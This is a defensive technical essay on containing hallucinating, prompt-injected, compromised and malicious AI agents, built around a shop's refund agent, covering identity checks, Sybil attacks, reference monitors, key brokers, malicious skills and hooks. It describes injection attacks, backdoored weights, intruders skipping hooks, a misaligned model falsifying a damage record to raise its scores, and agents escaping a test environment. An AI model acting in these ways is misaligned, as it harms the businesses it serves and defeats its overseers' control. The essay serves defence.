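The argument for relying on the model is that attacks are succeeding less often and most agents rarely meet a skilled attacker. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and 1 per cent of those succeed. At 200 tickets a day, the shop pays one fraudulent refund of at most 100 dollars about every 500 days. An agent that finishes 13 per cent fewer tickets would cost the shop far more. Anthropic also argued in March 2026 that most attackers still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, though it expected this to change.

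That calculation fails if the attempts aren't isolated. A fraudster who finds a text that works will send it again from other accounts, and the shop then loses as much as its rate limit allows. It also fails if one success does a lot of damage, as it would for an agent that can export the whole customer database.

One argument for limits outside the model is that reassuring test results have quickly gone out of date. By mid-2025 the fixed attacks in the older test suites no longer worked on leading models. That autumn *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting its attacks to each one, in many cases raising success rates from near zero to over 90 per cent. A year later new models had nearly stopped the human competitors' attacks, but the swarm then got through. A low success rate applies only to the attackers tested, whereas CaMeL's argument that a ticket can't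 add a step to the plan holds for any attacker.

That guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no serious bugs, the policy is correct, and no part of the system passes untrusted text off as an instruction, which is how the three connected agents failed. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone, even though several of these researchers work for companies that sell the models.

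The disagreement mostly concerns actions with a high L. The shop loses little by letting code decide which account receives a refund and which address receives an email, since legitimate tickets rarely need anything unusual there. It can't protect the wording of its replies in the same way. If a planted text leads the agent to tell a customer that she has no right to return a faulty lamp, the email still goes to the correct address and passes every check on its destination. The shop has to rely on the model to ignore such text.

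## Why is a verified identity not enough against a malicious agent?

The shop can limit what its own agent does because it controls that agent's runtime. It has no control over the assistant used by the man who claims 90 dollars for a rug that arrived intact. It could require customers' assistants to register and sign every claim, but the man's assistant would do both and the claim would still be false.

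Vargas, Xu and colleagues call such an action "authentic, permitted, and wrong" in *Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems*, a talk to a working group on dependable computing.

### Four claims about one request

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The assistant keeps the private key secret, and the shop holds the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key accepts, and changing a single digit of the message makes the signature invalid.

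Suppose a shop receives a signed message requesting a $90 refund on order 512 because the rug arrived torn. The shop can check four separate claims about the message.

| Claim | What the shop checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The signature, against the registered public key | This key signed the request |
| Authorisation | The shop's access rules | This key may file a refund claim on order 512 |
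| Delegation | A grant signed by the customer | The customer gave this assistant the right to file the claim |
| Attestation | A signed measurement of the running program | The assistant runs this version of this code |

Authentication checks possession of the key, so anyone with a copy passes. Authorisation lets whoever holds the key file claims, but the shop grants that permission before it sees any claim, so the permission doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

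Even a detailed delegation record can't establish that the person delegating is honest. Vargas and colleagues give the record seven fields: the principal, the agent, the scope, any further constraints, the period of validity, the rule for passing rights on, and a means of revocation. Such a record could establish that a customer permitted her assistant to file claims on order 512 until Friday, with no right to involve other agents.

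Attestation examines the agent itself, but it would not detect the fraudster's instruction to lie. Typically, the platform computes a hash of the program when it starts and signs the result. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, explains that this works inside a company because the company has already decided which programs should have access. The shop has no list of approved programs to check strangers' assistants against. Even if it had one, the fraudster could use the same commercial assistant as everybody else. He types his instruction in as text, which doesn't change the program's hash.

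Combining the four checks doesn't help either. Two customers could have the same assistant, the same kind of grant and the same order history, but one has a torn rug and the other an intact one. Both requests would pass all four checks, so no rule based only on those checks could accept one and refuse the other.

The four checks don't detect the fraudster's request, which serves its principal but harms the shop. They also don't detect a request made after an attacker hijacks an honest customer's assistant, which doesn't serve its principal.

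### Four cases with valid signatures

| Case | Authentication and authorisation | Delegation | Attestation | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agent, hostile owner | Pass | Passes | Passes | The owner is lying |
| Stolen credential | Pass | Passes if the thief took the grant too | Fails, if the receiver asks for it and the thief runs his own program | The principal never made the request |
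| Injected agent | Pass | Passes if the request is within the grant | Passes, since the attacker changed only what the agent reads | The attacker chose the request |
| One owner, many agents | Pass for each agent | Passes for each | Passes for each | The shop counts one person many times |

Better identity technology helps most against a stolen credential. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping attackers from obtaining tokens. Many tokens work for whoever presents them. The receiver can instead require proof that the sender also holds a private key, which makes a copied token useless by itself. But an intruder who controls the runtime may not need to steal the key, since he can have the runtime sign his requests.

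Vargas and colleagues give an example of a prompt-injected agent. A user called Sam logs in securely, asks her email assistant to summarise her unread messages and draft replies, and goes to a meeting. An invoice from someone called Monica contains 500 words of hidden instructions. Three steps down a chain of agents, the assistant starts a wire transfer, and the log records it as Sam's action. A grant limited to reading and drafting would have stopped the transfer. It wouldn't have stopped a variant of the attack in which a draft reply reveals details of Sam's meeting to Monica, because Sam asked for draft replies.

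Vargas and colleagues blame agent security failures on an "identity gap". Agents have authority but lack a cryptographic identity of their own, enforced limits on the authority they pass on, and a way to verify other agents. They trace every documented failure in their survey to at least one of these three deficits. This is hard to accept as a general diagnosis because they count excessive permissions as an identity problem, which covers almost any harmful action by an agent with too much access. Their own variant with the draft reply also passes every identity check.

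### Two hundred assistants and one owner

Suppose the shop lets each registered assistant collect up to 100 dollars in refunds a month before a person reviews its claims. A fraudster with n assistants can then collect

n × 100 dollars

a month. If he runs 200 assistants, the limit is 20,000 dollars, although each assistant has its own key and stays within its allowance.

John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of their data on many computers in case some are hostile. The copies give little protection if one person runs most of the computers under different names. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can't rule this out under realistic conditions. It could require each participant to solve a puzzle that takes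 a whole computer, but someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could pass as 50 participants, or more if the network doesn't test everyone at the same time.

Ratings and votes have the same weakness. A dishonest seller with 22 assistants can outvote 21 honest customers.

Vargas and colleagues' remedy is to make creating an identity cost more than the influence it is expected to bring. If registration costs 5 dollars and each assistant collects 90 dollars, then 200 assistants earn the fraudster 17,000 dollars after fees. To make this unprofitable, the fee would have to exceed 90 dollars, which few honest customers would pay to return a rug. Vargas and colleagues compare seven established access-control schemes and give none of them full marks for resisting Sybil attacks. They give full marks only to their own model, which is a design target and not yet a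 working system.

Tying the limit to something harder to multiply works better than charging a fee. Suppose the fraudster has 200 assistants, can pass as three different people, and has bought ten rugs at $90 each.

| What the limit attaches to | Limit | Most he can collect in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 100 dollars a month | 20,000 dollars |
| Each verified owner | 100 dollars a month | 300 dollars |
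| Each order | The price paid | 900 dollars |
| The shop's budget for refunds without review | 2,000 dollars a month | 2,000 dollars |

If all four limits apply at once, he can collect only the smallest amount, 300 dollars. The limits on orders and the budget also hold even if no one knows who is asking.

A limit per owner requires verifying each owner's identity, which puts off some honest customers and creates another store of personal data that could leak. The shop also has to decide who counts as the owner. If one company's assistant serves 10,000 customers, a limit of 100 dollars for the company would block nearly all of them. The shop should instead apply the limit to the customer named in the delegation record, which is a good reason to ask for that record.

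### What identity is good for

Giving each agent its own identity does help the shop after something has gone wrong, because the shop can trace an unauthorised payment to one agent and revoke only that agent's access. If 20 copies of an agent share one identity, the shop can't tell which copy made the payment, as Cisco's *Identity Is the Battleground* points out, and it can't cut off that copy without stopping the other 19. Cisco sells security products, but the argument holds regardless.

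Signed claims also help establish who is liable. If the shop takes the man with the intact rug to court, he can't easily deny that his assistant made the claim, although he can say that somebody stole the key. Attribution gets harder when several agents work together, and Li and colleagues at Perplexity warn that responsibility may then not be traceable to any one of them.

Revocation can't prevent harm done before somebody notices, and it may take time to work. Suppose the shop's manager needs six hours to notice wrong refunds and revoke the agent's token, but the payment provider accepts tokens for another hour before checking whether they are still valid. With the earlier limits on refunds, that extra hour raises the largest possible loss from 13,000 to 15,000 dollars. If one agent has passed rights to another, every agent in the chain has to lose them. Vargas and colleagues rate revocation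 across such chains as the least mature of the properties they examined, and found no benchmark that measures how long agents further down keep acting after revocation.

The shop has to block a malicious agent's owner, because revoking the agent's key achieves little if the owner can register a new one a minute later.

### Deterrence needs somebody to punish

Li and colleagues observe that desktop security relies on most users acting in good faith, on audits and real-world consequences deterring many of the rest, and on people acting fairly slowly. An agent can act much faster and has no reputation or savings of its own to lose, so deterrence has to work on its owner.

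Let G be what a fraudster gains from a false claim, d the chance that the shop detects it, a the chance that the shop can then reach him and make him pay, and F the penalty. If he cares only about money, the penalty deters him when

d × a × F > G

If an attacker stands to gain 90 dollars, with a 20 per cent chance of being detected and a 50 per cent chance of then being reached, the penalty has to exceed 900 dollars to deter him. If the registered owner is a shell company or a person whose documents he stole, the chance of reaching him is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough. With a deposit, the shop already holds the money and doesn't need to reach him, but at the same rate of detection the deposit would have to exceed 450 dollars.

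Some agents may have no owner for the authorities to reach. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a response to NIST from the think tank CNAS, warns of agents that earn money online, pay for their own hosting and operate without a human principal. It describes the minimum capabilities for this as "not far off" and names a platform, Conway, whose developers are trying to make it possible. This is still a forecast. A register of owners would not help the authorities punish such an agent, although they could contact the company hosting it.

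Deterrence also works poorly when the owner is honest but the model is misaligned. OpenAI was easy to find after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack. Liability could have given OpenAI a reason to take more care beforehand, but it deters the model only if the model's objective includes avoiding losses to its owner.

### Proposals for agent identity

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024. Each ID would identify one instance of a system, such as a particular chat session, and give access to information about it. They wanted IDs to help users check whether a system has a safety certificate, help investigators work out whom to investigate after an incident, and help people find whom to contact to shut down a faulty system. They thought the case for IDs was strongest where a system can have a large effect, for instance by making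 payments or contacting people.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that many websites already use for logins and permissions. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user allows the agent to do. South and colleagues also propose translating users' plain-language permissions into rules that software can enforce. They argue that a website needs to know whom an agent acts for before it can safely admit the agent and hold somebody accountable.

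South and colleagues' extension fills a gap in OAuth 2.0. Vargas and colleagues point out that OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 and covers one step, from a person to a service, while an agent may pass a task through a long chain of other agents. They credit the extension with limiting scope, preventing rights from growing as agents pass them on, and keeping the chain traceable. They don't credit it with resistance to Sybil attacks, and they classify it as a specification, the lowest level of maturity on their scale.

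In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. In the proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could greatly increase the scale and range of automated actions, and that organisations can't manage the risk unless they know which agents are acting and with what rights. Their open questions include how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to trace those actions to a person's authorisation.

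The initial project excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", so it wouldn't cover the fraudster's assistant. Booth and colleagues chose to begin inside organisations because agents are easier to see and control there. That is sensible, but a shop that follows the resulting guide will have dealt mainly with its own agents.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The main later output is a list of ten principles, which Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved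 when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover both consumer and enterprise uses.

These principles go well beyond identity. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI) is still open for comment.

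Hayum and colleagues ask for less, namely basic identity verification, which would at least let an agent judge another by its developer's reputation. They consider this a necessary minimum. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, protects the connection but doesn't provide information about who built the other agent, which model it runs or how its software works. Identity verification would help the shop avoid badly made assistants, but the fraudster can use a reputable one.

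### Signing a statement of intent

Several proposals would also have agents declare their goals. Hayum and colleagues suggest attaching "agent intention statements" to every deployment, so that others can check whether an agent follows its stated goals. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey its intent and how to log that intent in a tamper-proof record. Vargas and colleagues recommend recording a hash of the intent with every privileged action, and checking intent before wire transfers and other high-risk steps.

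A signature on such a statement shows who made it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. The fraudster's assistant can sign "obtain a refund for a torn rug" and then do that, so a monitor that compares its actions with its stated goal will find that they match. A misaligned model can also write what its overseers expect, if it knows what that is. Signing makes a lie harder to disown, which helps with liability, but only if the shop can discover the lie and reach the owner.

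Statements of intent are more useful for an honest agent under attack, provided the runtime records them before the agent reads untrusted text. Suppose the shop's runtime signs "answer ticket 512, refund at most 38 dollars to the original card" before the model reads the ticket. As with CaMeL's plan, the ticket can't change that statement, and a payment to a stranger's account would contradict it. If the agent writes its statement after reading the ticket, the attacker can dictate both the statement and the payment.

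The protection in that example comes mostly from checking the amount, the order and the recipient, which ordinary code can do. The shop could put the same three conditions in the agent's permissions and get the same protection without a statement of intent. A statement of intent adds the purpose, and judging whether an action serves a purpose is much harder. Vargas and colleagues say that for open-ended requests in natural language, no general procedure can prove that a model's interpretation matches what the user meant, although checks can be practical in narrow areas. They expect such a check to need another model call for each important decision, which makes it the most computationally demanding part of their design. The second model can also be wrong, as the automatic reviewers of coding agents sometimes are.

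The shop can find out whether the rug is torn by asking for it back before paying, so it doesn't need to know anyone's intent. Honest customers wait a few days longer for their money, but the check works no matter who signed the claim or how many assistants that person has.

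## What contains a compromised or malicious agent?

An intruder who controls the shop's runtime can switch off every limit, preview and log inside it. To contain them, the shop needs a check they can't reach from inside the agent. This check also works on a misaligned model because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### The reference monitor

James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what such a check must be like and called it a reference monitor. He wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers, as Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent* recounts, and had to expect that some users would exploit flaws in the design. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

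- every request for access goes through it
- the programs it checks can't alter it
- it is small enough for people to verify that it works

A permission gate inside the shop's runtime is likely to fail all three. A script in an add-on can contact the payment provider without going through the gate. The gate shares a process with the rest of the runtime, so an intruder elsewhere in that process can change the gate. Anyone who wants to verify the gate also has to verify all the code around it.

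*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that aims to meet the three requirements. It is designed to be the only connection between the model and the tools, it runs as a separate process, and it puts each call through a fixed series of checks, any of which can refuse the call. Whether it is the only connection depends on how an organisation installs it. PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a payment key left in a similar place would let the shop's agent bypass any monitor.

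The core of *Agenra* (2026) is small enough for a computer to check mathematical proofs about it. It examines each call and deducts any quota or approval the call uses before the tool runs. The proofs don't cover the ordinary code that passes calls to the core, the behaviour of outside tools, or the people who give approvals. The core can confirm that an approval exists but can't check the approver's judgment.

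A rule in the prompt can't serve as a reference monitor because planted text can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that moving the check outside the model isn't sufficient either. If the outside check is itself a language model, it still reads text the agent can influence.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the effects a monitor allows satisfy the written rules, whatever the agent proposes. The proof holds for any model, but it assumes that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies each one correctly. Suppose the shop's accounting program automatically pays a refund when an order's status changes to "returned". A monitor that treats the status change as a harmless edit will allow it, and the proof won't cover the resulting refund.

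### Brooker's box

In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies the same idea to agents that run in the cloud. He argues that people use agents because agents find their own ways to a goal, which makes it hard to guarantee anything by shaping how they think. Better prompts and training raise an agent's success rate, but he considers them insufficient for safety and wants exact rules in ordinary code outside the agent.

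In his design, each session runs in an isolated environment and can reach the outside only through a gateway, which offers the tools and checks every call. The network blocks all other traffic. His example is a rule that each order can have only one refund, which can't exceed the purchase price. The shop can then calculate its largest possible loss without knowing anything about the latest attack. If 1,000 orders averaging 60 dollars are open to refunds, the loss can't exceed 60,000 dollars. That is still a large loss, so the shop also needs a rate limit at the gateway.

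Brooker's sample policy is weaker than his example. It lets an account called "refund-agent" issue any refund below 500 dollars without checking the price or earlier refunds, so on its own it would let an intruder send 499 dollars repeatedly. To enforce one refund per order, the gateway has to record the refunds it has already paid. Fernandez (2026) argues more generally in *Agent Control Protocol* that individually valid requests can form a harmful pattern, which a check that looks at each request in isolation will miss. The shop's cap on total refunds per order is a better rule than one refund per order, because a customer with two broken lamps may need two refunds.

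Amazon sells the gateway that Brooker describes, but his argument applies to any gateway that an agent can't bypass. His argument covers what an agent does but mostly not what it says, so a compromised agent could still give customers false information in an email that the gateway permits.

### Five parts an attacker can take over

Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that analysts must examine the whole agent, because hostile behaviour can come from any of several parts and look the same from outside.

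| Part | Example in the shop | What the shop has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime code | A doctored update removes the refund limit | The runtime, from a clean release |
| Skill or tool | A returns add-on copies each order to its author | The add-on and whatever it installed |
| Memory | A saved note gives one customer standing approval | The note and any later notes based on it |
| Model weights | A downloaded model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in a ticket | The model and any versions tuned from it |
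| Credential | Somebody has a copy of the payment key | The key, at the payment provider |

Replacing part of a compromised agent helps only if that part is the source of the problem. For example, a new model will still follow a malicious note left in memory, and clearing the memory won't remove a harmful add-on.

Backdoored weights are especially hard to find by testing. The trigger may be a combination of ordinary words, a date, or a certain tool, so a model can pass every test in a chat window and behave differently inside the shop's runtime. But weights can't do anything by themselves. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated machine can't send data out, while a clean model with too many permissions can do substantial harm. He reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant led many agents to cause destruction together, although researchers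 have demonstrated the steps separately.

### What the runtime audit found

OpenClaw is far from "small enough to verify". Its repository contained 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files when Zhang and colleagues scanned it in June 2026. They counted 602 published security advisories between 31 January and 15 May, or nearly six a day, though that count partly reflects how many people were examining OpenClaw.

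Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty code for 446 of the advisories. They used the 229 published before April to write rules for two widely used scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the rules once on the 217 published later. Many of the rules flag a risky operation that lacks the necessary check, such as opening a file without confirming that it is inside the permitted folder.

| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the new rules added |
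|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These figures are somewhat generous because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the eventual repair changed, even if the warning was unrelated. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner with the new rules produced about 3,500 to 3,800 warnings. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 by hand and found six justified. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 24 per cent, so a maintainer would have to read many false alarms.

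The largest group of flaws, 77 of the 446, let somebody bypass an authorisation check. The rules did worst on flaws such as an incomplete list of forbidden commands, because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent can be unsafe even if every component is sound, for example if the runtime executes an add-on's set-up code before checking the permission gate. The audit covers only reported flaws in OpenClaw. It describes ways a runtime could be compromised but doesn't measure how often that has happened.

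### How many public skills are malicious?

A skill is a folder of instructions for an agent, often with scripts. People download skills from public marketplaces, and the agent follows the instructions and can run the scripts with all the access its session has.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful early count of malicious skills. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords and recorded their behavior. Two researchers confirmed as malicious 157 of the 762 skills that triggered a warning sign. A single actor had published about 85 of the 157 under imitated brand names. The marketplaces removed all 157.

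That is 0.16 per cent of the collection. The true share is probably higher, because the other 94,093 skills never ran and the limit of 60 seconds per run gave little chance of catching a skill that waits before doing anything malicious.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a share about 30 times as high in *Beyond Maliciousness*. In July and August, their automated review rated roughly one in twenty of 6,309 listings malicious or suspicious. The two shares aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the problem grew thirtyfold in half a year. Pandey and colleagues used partly different marketplaces, left out both the most popular and the unused skills, and counted a language model's verdict where Liu and colleagues required observed behaviour. They have not yet reported how many of the verdicts were correct. They read 140 skills that had passed the review and found none malicious,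 so probably at most about 2 per cent of the skills that passed are malicious.

Automated verdicts need this caution. *SkillsMetric* (2026) flagged 1.75 per cent of 138,133 skills from their instructions alone, and most of the highest scorers were legitimate security tools. In *Context Matters* (2026), at least one scanner flagged 16 per cent of a marketplace's skills with more than 1,000 installations, but the scanners disagreed widely about which skills were dangerous. Manual reviews are more reliable but cover less. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old copy of the marketplace ClawHub, but there was no time to check everything the detectors had flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports hidden malicious behaviour in 82 of 359 flagged skills.

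So nobody knows the overall rate, but a marketplace's own screening isn't enough. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven marketplaces, 262 of them in the three that claimed to have security checks.

Even a harmless skill adds to what a hijacked agent can do. Half the listings Pandey and colleagues examined showed signs of being able to run system commands, and 13 per cent showed signs of being able to read credentials. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, which removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but restricts nothing. Of the authors who supplied a list, 59 per cent left out something the skill could do.

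### Isolation and network limits

The shop can't vet every component perfectly, so it has to limit what a bad one can reach. Isolation means running the agent in a container or virtual machine with its own files and processes, so an intruder who takes over the agent doesn't automatically control the rest of the computer. This protection assumes the isolating software has no flaw the intruder can exploit and nothing valuable is inside with the agent. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

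Isolation also slows an attack that spreads from agent to agent. Suppose the shop has agents that read tickets and agents that handle billing, and each infected agent passes harmful text to others. Let a and d be the average number of new infections that an agent causes within its own group, and b and c the numbers it causes in the other group. The infection grows if

(a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + bc) > 1

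If a and d are both 0.5, the infection would die out within either group alone. If b and c are both 0.6, the total is 1.1, so the infection keeps growing because each group reinfects the other. In a similar example, Matsuoka gets 1.092, and isolating the agents and limiting what they save lowers it to 0.381. He chose the inputs to illustrate the effect, so neither result is a measured rate.

A network allow-list permits connections only to named destinations. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) implements a strict version in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which blocks a tool's connections to anything except one gateway. An intruder in the runtime can't change this without also gaining control of the kernel. Each destination the shop adds weakens the list, because an attacker may have an account at a permitted file-sharing service and can collect stolen data there.

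An agent can also do harm without a network connection. If an accounting program pays every refund it finds in a shared folder each night, an intruder who controls the agent can trigger a payment just by putting a file in that folder. *Stop Means Stop* acknowledges this gap, which also includes direct messages between programs on the same machine. *Kairos* (2026) addresses it by isolating the agent so that all its input and output passes through a monitor on the host machine. A monitor that inspects only tool calls can miss actions, because a compromised runtime may not declare everything it does.

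### A broker for the keys

If the payment key is in the runtime, an intruder can copy it and use it from anywhere. A broker is a separate program that keeps the key and acts on the agent's behalf:

1. The runtime sends the broker the order number and the amount, without a key.
2. The broker looks up the order itself and checks the price, earlier refunds and the rate limit.
3. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and sends it to the payment provider.
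4. The runtime gets the confirmation but never sees the key.

The provider has to refuse all other credentials, or an old key in a forgotten file would still work. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the agent has no permanent access to the systems it changes, and those systems reject any credential that isn't the broker's.

An intruder can still ask the broker for every refund the rules allow. With the limits described earlier, he could take $13,000 in six hours. The broker prevents him from raising that figure by rewriting the runtime.

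If the agent must hold a credential itself, a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copy. If a stolen refund token expires after 15 minutes and the provider applies the same rate limit, the thief can get at most 100 × (10 + 20 × 0.25), or $1,500. The short lifetime helps only if the thief has lost access to the runtime, since an intruder still inside can use each new token as it arrives.

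### Separation of duties, pinned versions and outside logs

The broker's checks are useless if the agent can write the facts they rely on. The misaligned model that pursued high satisfaction scores recorded an intact rug as damaged, and the broker then approved its refund. Separation of duties prevents this by assigning the damage record and the refund to different parties. The warehouse records the damage, and the agent can read that record but not edit it. *Protection of Information* lists this idea, as "separation of privilege", among the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. The separation fails if both parties share a weakness, for instance if one administrator password controls the agent and the warehouse records. The agent's credentials also shouldn't allow it to change the broker's rules.

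Pinning guards against a component that changes after the shop inspected it. The shop stores a hash of the approved version, and the loader refuses any file with a different hash. The check has to run outside the component and, ideally, outside the runtime. Pinning preserves whatever the shop approved, including a backdoor it missed. It also doesn't cover instructions that a skill downloads later, and a harmless-looking skill can tell an agent to fetch a malicious one. A pinned runtime doesn't receive security fixes either, so somebody has to review and approve new versions regularly. With OpenClaw publishing several advisories a day, a shop that pinned it in February and never updated it would have been running a version with hundreds of known flaws by May.

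To investigate any of this afterwards, the shop needs a log that the agent can't edit. The broker and the payment provider should write their own entries, since a compromised runtime may leave out its own actions. *Causality Laundering* also links the entries in a chain:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach. The chain protects entries from later alteration, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when written.

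### Rebuild the agent or remove its authority?

The shop can recover a compromised agent by revoking its credentials and rebuilding it from copies the attacker couldn't have altered. It has to rebuild all the affected parts before reconnecting the agent, since a leftover note in memory could cause the new runtime to install the harmful add-on again. It also has to know when the takeover began. If the note dates from March and the add-on from May, a backup from April would still contain the note. Only the rebuilt agent should get the new credentials.

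Rebuilding a malicious agent reproduces its hostile objective, because that objective comes from its owner or its weights. Operators must instead revoke the agent's authority, including its tokens, its entries on other systems' allowlists, and any rights it has delegated to other agents.

Removing an agent's authority is hard when several systems are involved. In IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an unfinished draft, one component decides to stop an agent, another sends the instruction, a gateway may carry it, and every enforcement point must receive and apply it. Any of these steps can fail, so a log entry marked "revoked" may record only that the instruction was sent. The shop can check whether the revocation worked by trying the old credentials at the payment provider, the mailbox and the database, and confirming that all three refuse them.

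### What are hooks worth on a compromised runtime?

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let one policy check work with agents from many makers. It began at the security company Zenity and came out as a public preview in May 2026. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

Agent Control Standard consists mainly of hooks, which are points where the runtime pauses for a decision. According to its launch announcement, these occur when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, saves something to memory, runs code or starts another agent. At each point, the runtime sends the details to a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which can allow, deny or modify the action. The standard also defines formats for logs and for an up-to-date inventory of the agent's models and tools.

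*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) defines a hook as "a callback the agent's host runs before an action executes". Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor. Under this definition, the protection depends on the host. Sample code in OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, the predecessor of ACS, works the same way. The agent's own process requests a decision from the guardian and stops the call if the decision is "deny". An intruder who controls that process can skip the request, send a false description of the call, or ignore the decision.

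| What has gone wrong | What the hooks can still do |
|---|---|
| The model is mistaken or has read a planted instruction | Stop any call that the policy forbids |
| Memory contains an attacker's note | Check notes as the agent saves them, and stop forbidden calls that result |
| A skill contains a malicious script | Stop the call that starts the script, but not control what it does once running |
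| The model is misaligned | Stop forbidden calls, unless the model can change the runtime |
| An intruder controls the runtime | Nothing, unless another system enforces the decision |

Hooks are therefore useful against most of the failures an organization is likely to see, but they aren't a reference monitor. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same initials, also leaves enforcement to the host. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* argues that rules in an agent's code can't guarantee that every agent process loads and obeys them. Aviatrix sells network controls to fill that gap, but its point is correct.

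Adoption is a more immediate problem. Montenegro (2026) found in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* that LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK had no built-in support for ACS as of June. He doubts that one standard will win, because control over permissions helps platforms keep their customers. He also thinks better software won't resolve unclear authorisation. If the manager authorises an agent to "clear the backlog", no record shows whether she authorised a particular refund, so the guardian has nothing to check the refund against.

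The shop can have the broker enforce the guardian's decision. The guardian signs an approval for one exact call, specifying the order, amount and recipient, and the broker pays only if the request includes a valid approval. *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses certificates in roughly this way. An intruder who skips the hook gets no refund, but he can still describe the case falsely, so the guardian should look up the price and the delivery record itself. The shop should also compare the guardian's approvals with the payment provider's records every day. A refund without a matching approval would mean somebody has found a way around the broker.

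## Which controls should a given deployment combine?

A broker outside the agent can contain an intruder, but it will still pay a customer twice for one broken lamp if its rules allow both payments. An idempotency key can stop the second payment but not the intruder, so the shop needs several controls. The table below shows what each control does about each kind of agent.

A control prevents harm if it stops an action before it takes effect, and bounds harm if it caps the loss. The compromised column assumes the worst case, in which an intruder controls the runtime. The malicious column covers a customer's agent whose owner is hostile. A misaligned model inside the shop's own runtime is roughly like a prompt-injected agent if it can't alter the runtime, and like a compromised one if it can.

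| Control | Hallucinating | Prompt-injected | Compromised | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | Prevents repeats, if the runtime makes the key and the receiver checks it | Nothing, because each planted request is a new operation | Nothing, because the intruder can make new keys | Nothing, because each false claim is a new operation |
| Check of dates, prices and totals in ordinary code | Prevents errors that break a rule | Prevents calls that break a rule, if the facts don't come from the ticket | Nothing, if the check runs inside the runtime | Prevents only claims that the shop's records contradict |
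| Rate limit | Bounds, if each action can do little harm | Bounds, if one limit covers all customer accounts | Bounds, if the broker or the provider applies it | Bounds, if it covers all the owner's agents together |
| Dry-run | Prevents, if a rule or a person acts on the preview | Prevents, if the preview comes from the call itself and somebody checks it | Nothing, because the intruder can fake the preview | Nothing, because the preview of a false claim is accurate |
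| Approval by a person | Prevents some errors, if requests are few | Prevents some attacks, if the approver sees the real recipient | Prevents some, if the broker pays only for the exact call approved | Prevents only if the approver can check the claim |
| Reversible effects | Bounds, if somebody notices before anyone relies on the change | Bounds changes to records, but does nothing about disclosure | Bounds, if a clean copy exists where the intruder can't delete it | Nothing, once the owner has the money |
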